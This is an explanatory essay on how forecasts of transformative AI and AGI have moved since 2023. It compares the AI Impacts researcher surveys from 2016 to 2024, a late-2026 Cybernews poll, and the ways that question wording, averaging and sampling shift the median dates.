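# Would forecasts of transformative AI be earlier if made today? How timelines have moved since 2023

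## What a timeline forecast says and what it means for one to get shorter

Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. People in the field call a forecast of its arrival a timeline. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has collected timelines from AI researchers four times, starting in 2016. Expert panels, forecasting websites and a few individuals also publish their own. The technology has changed a great deal since AI Impacts ran its largest survey in the autumn of 2023, so researchers might give earlier dates if asked the same questions in late 2026. Checking this requires knowing what a forecast contains, because comparing the dates of two forecasts is not enough to tell whether they agree.

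### The curve behind a date

A careful forecaster gives, for every future year, the probability that the milestone will have arrived by then, rather than naming a single year. These probabilities form a curve that rises over time. Forecasters usually summarize it with the years in which it passes 10%, 50% and 90%. The 50% year is the median date.

A made-up forecast with those points at 2030, 2047 and 2100 gives a 10% chance that the milestone arrives before 2030, a 40% chance that it arrives in the next seventeen years, a 40% chance that it arrives in the fifty-three years after that, and a 10% chance that it arrives later or never. (If a forecaster thinks the milestone may well be impossible, her curve can level off below 90%, and then there is no 90% point to report.) A second forecast, with points at 2042, 2047 and 2053, has the same median but gives practically no chance of arrival by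 2030. The two forecasts therefore mean very different things for a government deciding what it needs to have in place by that year.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023 and combined their answers into one probability curve. The curve gives machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which is the date most people quote.

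The 10% and 50% dates can also move in opposite directions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which respondents put a 10% chance on the automation of every occupation within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years, or by roughly 2036 and 2138. By 2023, the 50% date had moved up to 2116, while the 10% date had moved back to 2037. The timeline therefore shortened by about 22 years at the median but lengthened by about a year at the 10% date, which matters more to someone concerned mainly with the near term.

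Most forecasts are also conditional. For the question about tasks, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." For its newest dates, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). If governments or companies paused AI development for five years, the milestone would presumably come later, but that would not make either forecast wrong.

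### What the date is a date for

Lee (2026) compares three recent predictions in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The investor Nathan Benaich's yearly *State of AI Report* predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive in 2027, but doesn't define it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives 2028 for the automation of coding, and an expert panel gives a median of 2050 for AGI under a strict definition. Because the definitions differ, the 23-year gap can't be read as a disagreement about when the same event will happen. Lee also objects that nobody will be able to score the "AGI 2027" prediction.

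The table lists five recurring milestones, roughly from least to most demanding. Transformative AI comes last because it doesn't fit that scale.

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI does most intellectual work at least as well as capable humans; every forecast fills in the details differently |
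| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | For every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Transformative AI | AI changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did |

The automated coder is a milestone from the AI Futures Project. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it as an AI that the company would rather keep than its human engineers. It is the lowest bar because it concerns a single profession and the AI needn't beat engineers at everything they do. The same group applies this test to research staff to define the "superhuman AI researcher", a somewhat higher bar.

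The term AGI covers a wide range of capabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The panel in Lee's comparison uses a stricter definition: AI that surpasses a top-tenth professional at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what the human costs. The forecasting website Metaculus uses four conditions, one of which involves general robotic ability. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that the Metaculus definition is both too strict and too loose: robotics lags behind, so the robotics condition could delay the date, but a system could also meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most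 remote jobs. When the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, 22% answered that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample is small, but a similar share would be very unlikely to say that machines already do every task better and more cheaply than people.

HLMI is that stronger claim, and it includes physical work. It leaves out only those aspects of a task where being human is itself the advantage, such as being acceptable as a juror. FAOL replaces "every task" with "every occupation". On paper this should change very little, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and yet in each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys respondents placed FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI. For both, the instruction to respondents was to think of feasibility and ignore adoption. This is easy to get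 wrong: Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which the question's wording rules out. (Some respondents may have read it that way too.)

A small change in the share of human work a milestone covers can change its forecast by decades. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of people at three AI conferences about when AI would be able to do given shares of the tasks that humans are paid for. The median answers were 25 years for 90% of tasks and 50 years for 99%.

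Those researchers used shares of paid tasks as a stand-in for transformative AI. Some stand-in is necessary because the industrial-revolution definition describes an effect, while the other four describe abilities. Transformative AI could come before HLMI if automated research alone were enough to transform the economy, or well after it if adoption were slow. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, similarly distinguishes between the time until a system has some capability, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. People use "timeline" for all of these.

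### Earlier dates and fewer years left

Suppose a forecaster says in 2023 that her median date for HLMI is 2047, and says the same in 2026. Whether her timeline has become shorter depends on how we measure it. The median date hasn't changed, but the remaining time, meaning the years between the forecast and that date, has fallen from 24 years to 21.

The relation between the two is simple:

change in remaining time = change in median date − years elapsed

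For the repeated forecast, the remaining time changes by 0 − 3 = −3 years. Had she said 2049 in 2026, the remaining time would still have shrunk, from 24 years to 23, even though she had become more pessimistic about progress. A forecaster who always says HLMI is twenty years away moves the date one year later every year.

Reports of shrinking timelines often confuse less remaining time with an earlier forecast date. Writing about the second AI Impacts survey in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) said that the HLMI timeline had become about eight years shorter since 2016. That is correct for remaining time, which fell from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years had simply passed between the surveys. The median date had moved only two years, from 2061 to 2059. Grace and colleagues later cleaned the data again and got 2060, which reduces the change to one year.

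In other cases, the passage of time explains very little of the change. 80,000 Hours describes the Metaculus forecast for AGI as falling from 50 years away to five within four years. Passing time accounts for about four of those 45 years, and the other 41 come from an earlier forecast date. Executives tend to give the time remaining, so readers have to convert it to a date themselves. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* recounts that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, or about 2030 to 2035. By the autumn of 2026 he was saying 2028 or 2029, so the date itself had moved earlier.

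Even if the forecast date for HLMI hasn't changed, anyone who has to prepare for it has three fewer years in 2026 than in 2023. The remaining time is therefore worth knowing, but a drop in it isn't evidence that anyone has changed their mind. The claim that forecasts would be earlier if made today is about the median date.

### Who makes the forecasts

Surveyed researchers have published at leading AI conferences and answer a questionnaire once. They know the technology, but Grace and colleagues caution that they may lack forecasting skill. A standing panel puts questions to a fixed group at intervals. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) does this with experts and with superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents LEAP's ninth wave, from May and June 2026. Forecasting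 platforms such as Metaculus let anyone enter a probability and revise it at any time, and combine the entries into a running aggregate. Individuals with published models derive their dates from stated assumptions that others can inspect. For example, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers and extrapolate the growth of that speed-up until it reaches the level they expect of an automated coder.

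Heads of AI companies fit none of these descriptions. 80,000 Hours says they have the best view of what is coming next but also an incentive to exaggerate. Their definitions are often vague. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and the public take the matter more seriously. It would be a mistake to read such statements as survey answers.

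### Three ways to ask again

"If forecasters were asked today" sounds like one experiment. There are at least three, and they needn't agree.

One could survey the same people again. Any difference between their old and new answers is then a change of mind, which is the easiest kind of change to interpret. But people may remember their old answers and stay close to them, some will drop out, and a group first surveyed in 2023 includes nobody who entered the field later.

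A survey can also draw a fresh sample from the same population by the same rule, as AI Impacts does. For its fourth round, covered by the Hungarian business site Portfolio in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers wrote to nearly 20,000 people who had published at the same six venues as before and kept 1,580 respondents. But the people who satisfy the rule change over time. Staff at the companies building the most advanced systems have been publishing less at those venues, and the researchers think the sample probably underrepresents them. AI Impacts also collected these answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so they are nearly two years behind the "today" in the question.

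Finally, one could ask whoever counts as an expert now. A list from late 2026 might well include engineers inside the big laboratories who publish nothing, or people whose earlier forecasts turned out well. Changing the list can change the median even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 70 of a hundred experts say 2060 and 30 say 2035, so the median is 2060. If the next list has 40 people from the late camp and 60 from the early one, the median drops to 2035. Forecasts do vary between groups. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the conference people were attending made a significant difference to every forecast, and that the earliest dates came from a conference on human-level AI.

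Such a shift is harder to interpret. People close to the most advanced systems may give earlier dates because they have better information, or because people who expected AGI soon went to work on it. The median alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, and both are probably true to some degree.

### The field in autumn 2023 and in late 2026

When Grace and colleagues sent out their questionnaire, ChatGPT was less than a year old and GPT-4 had been out for about half a year. The systems respondents had in mind mostly answered questions in a chat window, and a person did whatever came next. By late 2026 AI companies were selling agents, systems that use software tools to carry out many steps of a task on their own, and were using them to build further AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that the company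 was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so outsiders can't properly check the figure. Its chief executive had meanwhile called on the industry to slow down. *AI #196*, a newsletter by thezvi, reports that a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, but a newsletter is weak evidence for such a large claim. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that the real work AI manages inside those companies is far shorter and simpler than benchmark trends would suggest, and that the gap is widening. Naam still calls the capabilities impressive and disputes only the projections.

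## Surveys of AI researchers from 2016 to 2026

AI Impacts asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, making this the longest-running survey of its kind. Katja Grace, who led all four rounds, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the team added some questions over time but made only minor edits, to keep the task descriptions accurate. New wording is therefore unlikely to explain changes in the forecast dates, although new respondents could.

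### How AI Impacts collects the answers

AI Impacts chooses its respondents by where they publish. In 2016 and 2022 it wrote to researchers with papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and it used the same six venues in 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The added venues explain much of the increase in 2023, and researchers from the old and new venues had similar opinions.

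Grace's team sends each author a personal e-mail with a deliberately vague description of the topic, which in 2023 was "the future of AI progress". The team also pays participants and sends many reminders, to hear from researchers who don't have strong feelings about the future of AI as well as those who do. The response rate was 15% in 2023, somewhat higher in 2016 and only 10% in 2024. AI Impacts compares this with Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median rate of 26% but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. The AI Impacts rates are therefore fairly ordinary for mailings of this size.

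A low response rate distorts a trend less than it distorts a single forecast date. If researchers who expect HLMI soon are always more likely to reply, every round's forecast will be too early by a similar amount, and the difference between two rounds will still be about right. The difference will be wrong only if the mix of people who reply changes. The response rate fell by a third between 2023 and 2024, which may have changed that mix, so the shift in forecasts between those two rounds is the least reliable.

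Each respondent answers only part of the questionnaire. In 2023, 1,714 randomly selected respondents gave dates for HLMI (machines do every task better and more cheaply than people), and 774 gave dates for FAOL (machines do every occupation better and more cheaply than people). Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%.

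### The dates from all four rounds

The table gives those 50% dates. The first three rows follow Grace and colleagues and also list the other figures in circulation. The dates in the last row come from the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

| Fieldwork | Respondents | HLMI | Years left | FAOL | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 or 2138 | 120 or 122 |
| 12 June to 3 August 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 | 2164 | 142 |
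| 5 to 24 October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

Most of the double entries come from reprocessing and rounding. For HLMI in 2022, Portfolio still prints 2059, the date from before the second cleaning of the data. Using that date, the forecast moved by twelve years between 2022 and 2023, compared with thirteen in the paper on the 2023 survey. For FAOL in 2016, the original paper's 122 years give 2138, but Grace and colleagues now list 2136, probably because they recomputed that as well. For FAOL in 2023, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* repeats the earlier calculation and gets 2110, while the published paper has 2116. Both have 2047 for HLMI.

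These differences are too small to affect the overall picture, but one can mislead badly. An appendix to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the 2016 survey, lists 100 years (2116) as the median of the individual answers for a 50% chance of FAOL. The 122-year figure comes from the averaged curve, which very late answers pull later. The averaged curve for 2023 also gives 2116. Someone who compared the two 2116 figures would conclude that researchers hadn't changed their view of FAOL in seven years, when the averaged curve had moved about twenty years earlier.

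### Six flat years and two drops

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one or two years earlier, while the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 26 to 28 years later, so it is hard to say that timelines shortened.

Some of the movement in FAOL could be noise. If AI Impacts divided its respondents in 2022 as it did in 2023, only about 200 people answered the FAOL question, and in 2016 only about 100. With so few answers, a handful of people who expect full automation in the year 3000 can shift the average noticeably. But some of the change may be real, because answers also shifted on the questions about particular jobs that came just before FAOL in the questionnaire. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for automating truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, and an earlier date only for the fourth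 occupation, AI researcher. They had apparently become more doubtful about automating physical and face-to-face work, and less doubtful about automating their own.

From 2022 on, the HLMI date moved earlier by 13 years and then by 5, and the FAOL date by 48 years and then by 18. The second and third surveys were about fourteen months apart, as were the third and fourth, so we can compare the two shifts directly. The second shift was much smaller for both milestones.

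It looks as though researchers changed their minds far more about FAOL than about HLMI, but this is mostly because FAOL was further away to begin with. The thirteen-year move in HLMI took away 34% of the 38 years then remaining. The 48-year move in FAOL took away 34% of 142 years. In the next step the figures were 21% for HLMI and 19% for FAOL. The 10% date for HLMI went from 2029 to 2027 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which is two of the seven years then remaining, or a little under a third. It seems that respondents shrank the whole schedule by roughly a common factor, rather than moving everything forward by the same number of years. (With dates rounded to whole years, the match is probably closer than the data really justify.)

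The drop between 2022 and 2023 is too large to be an accident of sampling. Grace and colleagues tested it on the respondents who had named a year for each of three given probabilities. They used Yuen's test, which compares two averages after discarding the most extreme answers. If opinion had stayed the same, a difference as large as the one in HLMI would occur in about 1 of every 10,000 surveys, and one as large as the difference in FAOL in about 50. The other half of the respondents had named a probability for each of three given years, which tends to produce later dates. Even this group put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 for all respondents in 2022.

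The larger sample in 2023 made the average forecast more precise, but individual forecasts remained as scattered as before. Grace and colleagues point out that the added precision doesn't mean respondents agreed more.

### Why the dates fell between 2022 and 2023

The 2022 survey closed in early August. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and GPT-4 in March 2023. Grace and colleagues call the period "an eventful year of broad AI progress" and also mention two widely signed open letters about AI safety, from the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, and the first moves towards regulation by governments around the world. They describe what was happening when people answered, but not which of these events moved the forecast dates.

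Researchers could have given earlier dates because the new systems were better than they had expected, or because people around them had started talking about AGI. ChatGPT caused both, so we can't tell the two explanations apart by timing. We also can't follow individuals from one survey to the next. Only 738 people answered in 2022, so at least 2,040 of the 2,778 respondents in 2023 hadn't taken part the year before, and the drop is mostly a difference between two groups of people.

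Other answers in the same surveys give some clues, and they are a bit puzzling. Respondents' forecasts for 32 individual tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven of the 32 moved later. AI Impacts also asks people whether progress in their own area was faster in the first or the second half of their time working in it. In 2023, 60% said the second half, up from 56% in 2022 but below the 67% of 2016. If researchers had concluded that their field was suddenly moving much faster, one would expect to see more of it here. (The question is a blunt instrument, though: someone who has worked in an area for twenty years is comparing decades, and one remarkable year hardly shows.)

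Respondents brought the arrival of HLMI forward by a third, but their view of what would happen afterwards also changed little. In both years, the median respondent gave about an even chance that, if AI systems did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median chance of a dramatic speed-up in technology was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty, the same as in 2016.

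One possible explanation is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed researchers' minds mainly about generality. A single system could now write essays, answer questions and produce code, so "every task" may have started to look like one problem instead of thousands. That would make HLMI forecasts much earlier without much change to the forecast for any single task. The same pattern could also appear if researchers got caught up in the excitement, since forecasts of a vague and distant milestone shift more easily than forecasts of a concrete one. The survey data don't rule out either explanation.

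There is some evidence, however, that the forecasts did not reflect excitement alone. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they began working in it, and then assumed that the rest would go at the same speed. A researcher who has spent ten years in an area and thinks it has covered a third of the distance would get another twenty years. The median result was 19 years, compared with 24 years when respondents were asked directly about HLMI. Human-level performance in one area is easier than HLMI, so the two figures are reasonably consistent. The calculation also leaves out any acceleration, which most respondents said they had seen. The 2047 date for HLMI was therefore roughly in line with what respondents reported about their own work, but the 93 years they gave for FAOL was not.

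### The survey of December 2024

For the fourth round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 e-mail addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 for the analysis after removing those from people it had contacted by mistake. The removed responses were nearly a quarter of the total, which suggests that a fair number of the invitations went to the wrong people. The 10% response rate is therefore only a rough guide to the share of intended researchers who took part.

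(AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time. That doesn't fit its own figure of 2,778 respondents for the year before, and is presumably a sentence left over from the earlier round.)

The 50% date for HLMI was 2042. Portfolio summarizes the series as a time horizon that shrank from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Eight years of that 27-year drop came from the passage of time, so the date itself moved 19 years earlier. Nearly all of that shift happened over the last two intervals between surveys, from the summer of 2022 to the end of 2024.

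The forecast for FAOL was 2098, 56 years after the one for HLMI. The gap is still very large, though it has narrowed from 104 years in 2022 and 69 in 2023. According to Portfolio, the researchers say the reason for it is unclear, but differences in the definitions and in how they asked the questions may contribute. Forecasts for both moved in the same direction, which helps in judging whether timelines have shortened, but the gap makes it harder to judge when to expect HLMI.

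Respondents had also become more worried. The median chance they gave that future AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, up from 5% the year before. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high numbers. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 26% of respondents put the chance at 25% or more. Respondents were split on which speed of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic: 34% chose faster than now, 34% slower and 29% the current speed. The share who chose much slower had grown from 5% to 9%. Forecast dates moved earlier as estimates of the risk rose, but the survey can't show whether the same individuals changed their answers to both questions.

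This round's main weakness as a guide to opinion in late 2026 is its age. The answers were already 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and respondents hadn't seen any of the models released in 2025 and 2026.

The fourth survey shows that by the end of 2024, the dates forecast in the 2023 survey were already too late to reflect researchers' opinions. When AI Impacts asked the same kind of people again, the forecast date was five years earlier. The exact size of that change is uncertain because the response rate was lower, and people at the leading companies were probably missing more often than in previous rounds. AI Impacts lists no round after 2024, so any change in opinion since then has to be inferred. More time has now passed since the fourth survey than passed between the third and the fourth. The two shifts so far, thirteen years and then five, are also too few and too different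 in size to extend into 2026 with any confidence.

### Polls without arrival dates

Other polls of researchers do little to fill the gap because several included no question about dates. Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey in which 51% of AI researchers agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. The 51% could include researchers who expect AGI in 2030 and others who expect it in 2130.

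The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely it is that advanced AI will cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk at between 60% and 80%. Others thought it was low, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to give an estimate. Anyone who answers 60% must think there is at least a 60% chance that AI capable of causing such an outcome will exist before 2050. A low answer doesn't indicate a timeline, because the respondent may expect such AI next year and think it will be safe.

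### The Cybernews poll of October 2026

The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about the arrival of AGI in an online poll from 1 to 9 October 2026. The participants had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning, including preprints, which authors post before peer review. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it was not originally trained for.

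Playtech reports that, besides the 22.3% of respondents (23 of 103) who said that AGI already exists, 24.3% (25) expected it within the next two years and 19.4% (20) in three to five years. Only 3.9% (4) thought it was impossible. The median answer was three to five years, or roughly 2029 to 2031, even counting everyone outside these four groups as expecting AGI later.

That is at least eleven years earlier than the 2042 of the last AI Impacts survey, but it doesn't belong in the table, mainly because the Cybernews definition is less demanding. A system that can't wire a house, or that costs more than a person does, could meet it and still fall far short of HLMI. Answers in the same poll about superintelligence, meaning AI that considerably exceeds the best human experts in a wide range of intellectual fields, show how much a more demanding definition matters. Only 5.9% said that superintelligence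 already exists, while 20.6% expected it in six to ten years and 12.7% thought it might take more than 25.

The respondents also differ. AI Impacts tries to contact every author it can find at six selective venues, whereas Cybernews required only a contribution to a preprint. This could bring in people from AI companies who have stopped publishing at the big conferences, as well as people only loosely connected to the field, and either group might shift the dates. Even if the 103 respondents had been a perfectly random sample, the 22.3% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

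The form of the answers also differs, since Cybernews reported how many people chose each period, while AI Impacts collects probabilities and averages the resulting curves. In 2016, the averaged curve for full automation of labor reached 50% about twenty years later than the median individual answer, so part of the gap between 2030 and 2042 could come from the calculation alone.

The poll's timing may also have affected the results. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes growing tension over AI safety, made worse by the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, who had spoken of fears that humanity could disappear before the end of the decade. A poll taken in such weeks may attract people who want to make a point in either direction. The results also come from a single round, so they don't show whether the same people would have given later dates in 2023.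 They probably would have, at least those who now say that AGI exists, but this is a guess, since Cybernews didn't measure it.

The answers are also hard to reconcile. More than half of the researchers, 52.4%, said that reaching AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. Another 26.2% said that current methods might be enough, and 19.4% said that they are enough. Yet 66% said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19 of the 103 must have said both that AGI requires a breakthrough and that it exists or will arrive within five years. Some may expect the breakthrough soon. Others may have had a different idea of AGI in mind for each question. Alliancy takes the split over whether AGI already exists as a sign that researchers still disagree about what the term means.

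## How wording, calculation and sampling change a survey's median

The survey answers that AI Impacts collected in October 2023 give several dates for when machines can do all human work, five of which are in the table. The 2073 date is from Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts, and the others are from Grace and colleagues.

| Answers used | How they are combined | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
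| HLMI, people who named a year for each probability | Average of the curves | 2040 |
| HLMI, everyone | Average of the curves | 2047 |
| HLMI, people who named a probability for each year | Average of the curves | 2057 |
| HLMI and FAOL together | Middle value of the curves | 2073 |
| FAOL, everyone | Average of the curves | 2116 |

All of these answers come from one survey conducted over three weeks, so the 76-year gap between 2040 and 2116 is not due to people changing their minds. The HLMI date moved by only 18 years between the 2022 and 2024 surveys. A change in wording or calculation could easily have produced a shift that large, so it matters whether AI Impacts kept both the same.

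### Every task and every occupation

The questions about every task (HLMI) and every occupation (FAOL) mean almost the same thing, yet their forecast dates were 69 years apart in 2023 and 56 years apart in 2024. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi asks whether respondents expect AI that is better than humans at everything to go unused for several generations.

AI Impacts randomly assigned different people to the two questions, so few if any individuals contradicted themselves. But two large random groups should hold similar views on average, so something about the questions must have led them to such different dates.

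The word "every" can't be the whole explanation, because in 2023 respondents also gave later dates for automating two individual occupations, AI researcher and surgeon, than for HLMI. Taken literally, these answers mean that machines would be better than people at every task involved in surgery and still be unable to replace a surgeon. People seem to give later dates when they think about jobs than when they think about tasks.

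Grace and colleagues point out two other differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Someone who fears a world war or a ban on AI research could therefore reasonably give a later date for FAOL. But this probably explains little of the gap. The averaged FAOL curve reaches 20% around 2051, when the HLMI curve is already above 50%. For disruption alone to explain this, respondents would have to think it more likely than not that a disaster or a ban would stop AI within three decades.

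The order of the questions looks like a more promising explanation. After the questions about four specific jobs, respondents name an occupation that they expect to be among the last to be automated, and give a date for it. So they have just thought about the hardest case they could come up with when they reach the FAOL question, which is about "all occupations". Many named work close to their own, with 91 answers under computer and mathematical occupations, the largest category, and 77 under the sciences. The HLMI question doesn't prompt anyone to look for exceptions. AI Impacts could test this explanation by asking half of the FAOL group about all occupations first.

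Sarma and colleagues also treat the gap as an effect of wording, but they describe HLMI as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human." The definition that respondents saw was nearly as demanding as FAOL. If HLMI were as Sarma and colleagues describe it, it would be a much easier milestone than FAOL, and a large part of the gap would reflect a real difference in difficulty.

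Articles that give a date from the 2023 survey usually give only the earlier one, for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also splits its respondents by the form of the question. Half of them name the year by which a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, which AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing. The other half get the fixed-years framing and give the probability that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI, the last period is 40 years. This was a mistake in an early survey, and AI Impacts has kept it so that the rounds stay comparable.)

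The two forms ask for points on the same curve, but in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, people who named years put HLMI 17 years away and people who named probabilities put it 34 years away. The unprocessed answers also differ. The median respondent asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of arriving wrote "20 years", while the median respondent asked for the chance that it would arrive within 20 years, by 2043, wrote "30%".

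The same effect appears for nearer milestones. Half of the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance or less that a retail salesperson's job could be automated by 2043. In the other group, about 85% said the chance would reach 50% by 2043 or earlier.

Neither Grace and colleagues nor Adamczewski explains why this happens. One possible reason is that asking people for the year by which a milestone has a 90% chance of arriving suggests that it is certain to arrive eventually, so they pick a year they can imagine. When people are asked for a probability instead, they can answer 0%, and many do. The median answer for FAOL within ten years was 0%.

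We don't know which form gets closer to what researchers think. They may not have a settled view to measure, and Adamczewski mentions that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" for this reason. AI Impacts combines the answers to both forms, which is sensible, but 2047, the most quoted date in the field, therefore depends partly on the fifty-fifty split between them. The fixed-probabilities form alone would have given 2040.

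This affects comparisons between rounds much less, because AI Impacts has used both forms from the beginning. In 2023 the split for HLMI was 875 to 837. Even a 60 to 40 split in another round would have moved the combined date by less than two years.

### From three answers to one date

AI Impacts gets its 50% dates by averaging one curve per respondent, a procedure that goes back to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. Grace and colleagues first remove incomplete answers and those in which the probability falls over time, which is logically impossible. They then fit a gamma curve to each person's three points. This is a smooth probability curve with two adjustable numbers, one for how stretched out it is and one for its shape, which they choose to match the respondent's probabilities as closely as possible. For every future year, they take the mean of the probabilities from all the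 curves, and they publish the year in which this mean reaches 50%.

A small example shows how the averaging works. Take three respondents whose median dates are 5, 10 and 200 years away, and assume that each has a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of arrival in the coming year, if the milestone hasn't arrived yet, is always the same. This is the simplest kind of gamma curve. For a respondent with a median of m years, the formula is

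chance of arrival within t years = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

| Respondent's median | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 13.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 75% | 85% |
| 10 years | 50% | 61% |
| 200 years | 3% | 5% |
| Average | 43% | 50% |

The averaged curve reaches 50% after about 13.5 years, although the middle respondent's median is 10. If only the most sceptical respondent changes her forecast, lowering her median from 200 years to 50, the averaged curve reaches 50% after about 11.6 years. A newspaper could then report that experts had shortened their timelines by about two years, even though two of the three hadn't changed their forecasts.

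One person can pull the average only so far. If the sceptic says "never", her probability is zero in every year, but the average still reaches 50% after 14.5 years. For the same reason, it hardly matters what number AI Impacts substitutes for "never". In 2023 it used 100 million years, and in 2022 it used the latest year that anyone else had given. Grace and colleagues report that the choice made no difference to the results.

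The FAOL forecasts include a large group of sceptics. When Adamczewski plotted each respondent's probability of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, he found one cluster near 0% and another near 100%, with few people in between. The averaged curve therefore rises very slowly. In his repeat of the original calculation, it reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 and 80% only in 2843. The HLMI curve reaches 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047.

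This makes the FAOL date much more sensitive to small changes in the sample. If one respondent in a hundred switched from "never" to "very soon", both averages would rise by one percentage point, which would move the HLMI date by about half a year and the FAOL date by about two years. The real effect is probably larger, because both curves flatten as they approach 50%. Of the 774 people who answered the FAOL question in 2023, about forty making that switch could have shifted its date by a decade.

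The FAOL date of 2116 is also largely an extrapolation, so it depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curves. Half of the respondents gave probabilities only for the next 50 years, up to 2073, and their median answer for 2073 was 10%. For most of them, the 50% point falls after 2073 and has to be estimated from the gamma curve.

At the early end, averaging has the opposite effect and makes dates earlier, because a minority with very short timelines is enough to lift the average probability to 10%. The published curve gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. The median response reached 10% later under both of AI Impacts' question formats, in 2028 among people who named years and in 2033 among those who named probabilities.

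### Adamczewski's reanalysis

AI Impacts announced Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 answers in December 2024. He changed four things.

Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves because a curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points. When the fit is bad, the curve tends to match two of the points and miss the third. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski's curves pass exactly through all three points. Reassuringly, switching to them made little difference to the combined result.

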